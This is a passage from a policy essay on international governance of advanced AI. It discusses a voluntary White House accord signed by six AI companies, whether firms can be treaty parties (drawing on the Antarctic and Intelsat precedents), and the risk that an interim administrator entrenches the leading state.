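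The White House accord of 29 September covers companies. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all three. The accord is voluntary and names no common auditor or testing method. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

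The accord covers whether companies can control their systems, but not what they may do with the power those systems bring. Since then, American policy has aimed to protect gains from AI. The Justice Department announced a task force on 5 November, and Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) traces it to the president's directive that America keep leading the world in AI. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which would presumably include the draft rule.

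The two governments could still use the incident channel and the dialogue to discuss a narrower proposal. If they ever agree on testing methods, they could, without giving anything up, add a clause that bars either from citing the tests as evidence of who leads.

### Companies as parties

The governments that negotiated the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 ran nearly everything in Antarctica. Article IV covers private explorers only because their acts might have given their government a basis of claim. With AI, companies themselves would hold much of the power, and no treaty binds them directly.

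A government can make a promise on companies' behalf and pass laws to enforce it, as the Outer Space Treaty requires for launches. That works if the government is stronger than the company, but a state whose army and pension system depended on a supplier's models would find it awkward to fine that supplier. Companies also have legal remedies that explorers lacked, since many investment treaties let a foreign firm claim compensation from a state that deprives it of its property. A freeze that took away expected profits could lead to such claims, so the parties would have to exclude them in the treaty text.

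An agreement made directly with companies can also be incomplete, because companies can decline to sign. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, even though OpenAI and Anthropic, which did sign, rent chips from Microsoft and Amazon.

Intelsat is a better model. In 1964 governments signed one agreement, and the bodies that would run the satellites, including the private American company Comsat, signed a companion agreement. A freeze on AI gains could work the same way, with companies accepting duties directly and governments answering for their companies.

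### Whoever runs the interim arrangement

An interim rule needs an administrator. Under the draft above, the administrator would judge what counts as a gain and whether a government can really take back its pension system. Under MacAskill's plan, it would also decide when AI has crossed the threshold. The administrator would see everyone's secrets, and any replacement would probably need its consent.

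MacAskill writes that, for political feasibility, his convention would probably still have "the US calling the shots". He also suggests that whichever country or project controls superintelligence might grow into something like a world government. If he is right on both points, the state most likely to need restraining would write the rules and might then never need to replace them.

This fear has some historical support. In 1920 the League of Nations gave South Africa a mandate to govern what is now Namibia until its people could govern themselves. The UN General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, and the International Court of Justice advised in 1971 that South Africa's presence was illegal, but Namibia became independent only in 1990. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, along with the privileged status of the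 five recognized nuclear-weapon states.

The Soviet Union rejected the American Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the refusal to a Soviet belief that the plan would cement American dominance, and that they expect rivals to react similarly to AI proposals that preserve one country's lead.

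Having no interim rule also entrenches whoever is ahead, probably faster than a rule would. The parties could do without a central administrator by inspecting each other, as the Antarctic parties do. Inspection works for Antarctic stations, where an observer can see most of what matters, but it would work less well for deciding whether a country's growth came from AI.

Interim administrators sometimes lose their position. Comsat managed Intelsat under the interim agreements and held more than half of the votes. The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped any member's votes at 40 per cent and later moved management to Intelsat's own staff. The other members had leverage because a call from New York to Paris needs a ground station in France. A country whose AI did all its work might not depend on other countries in this way.
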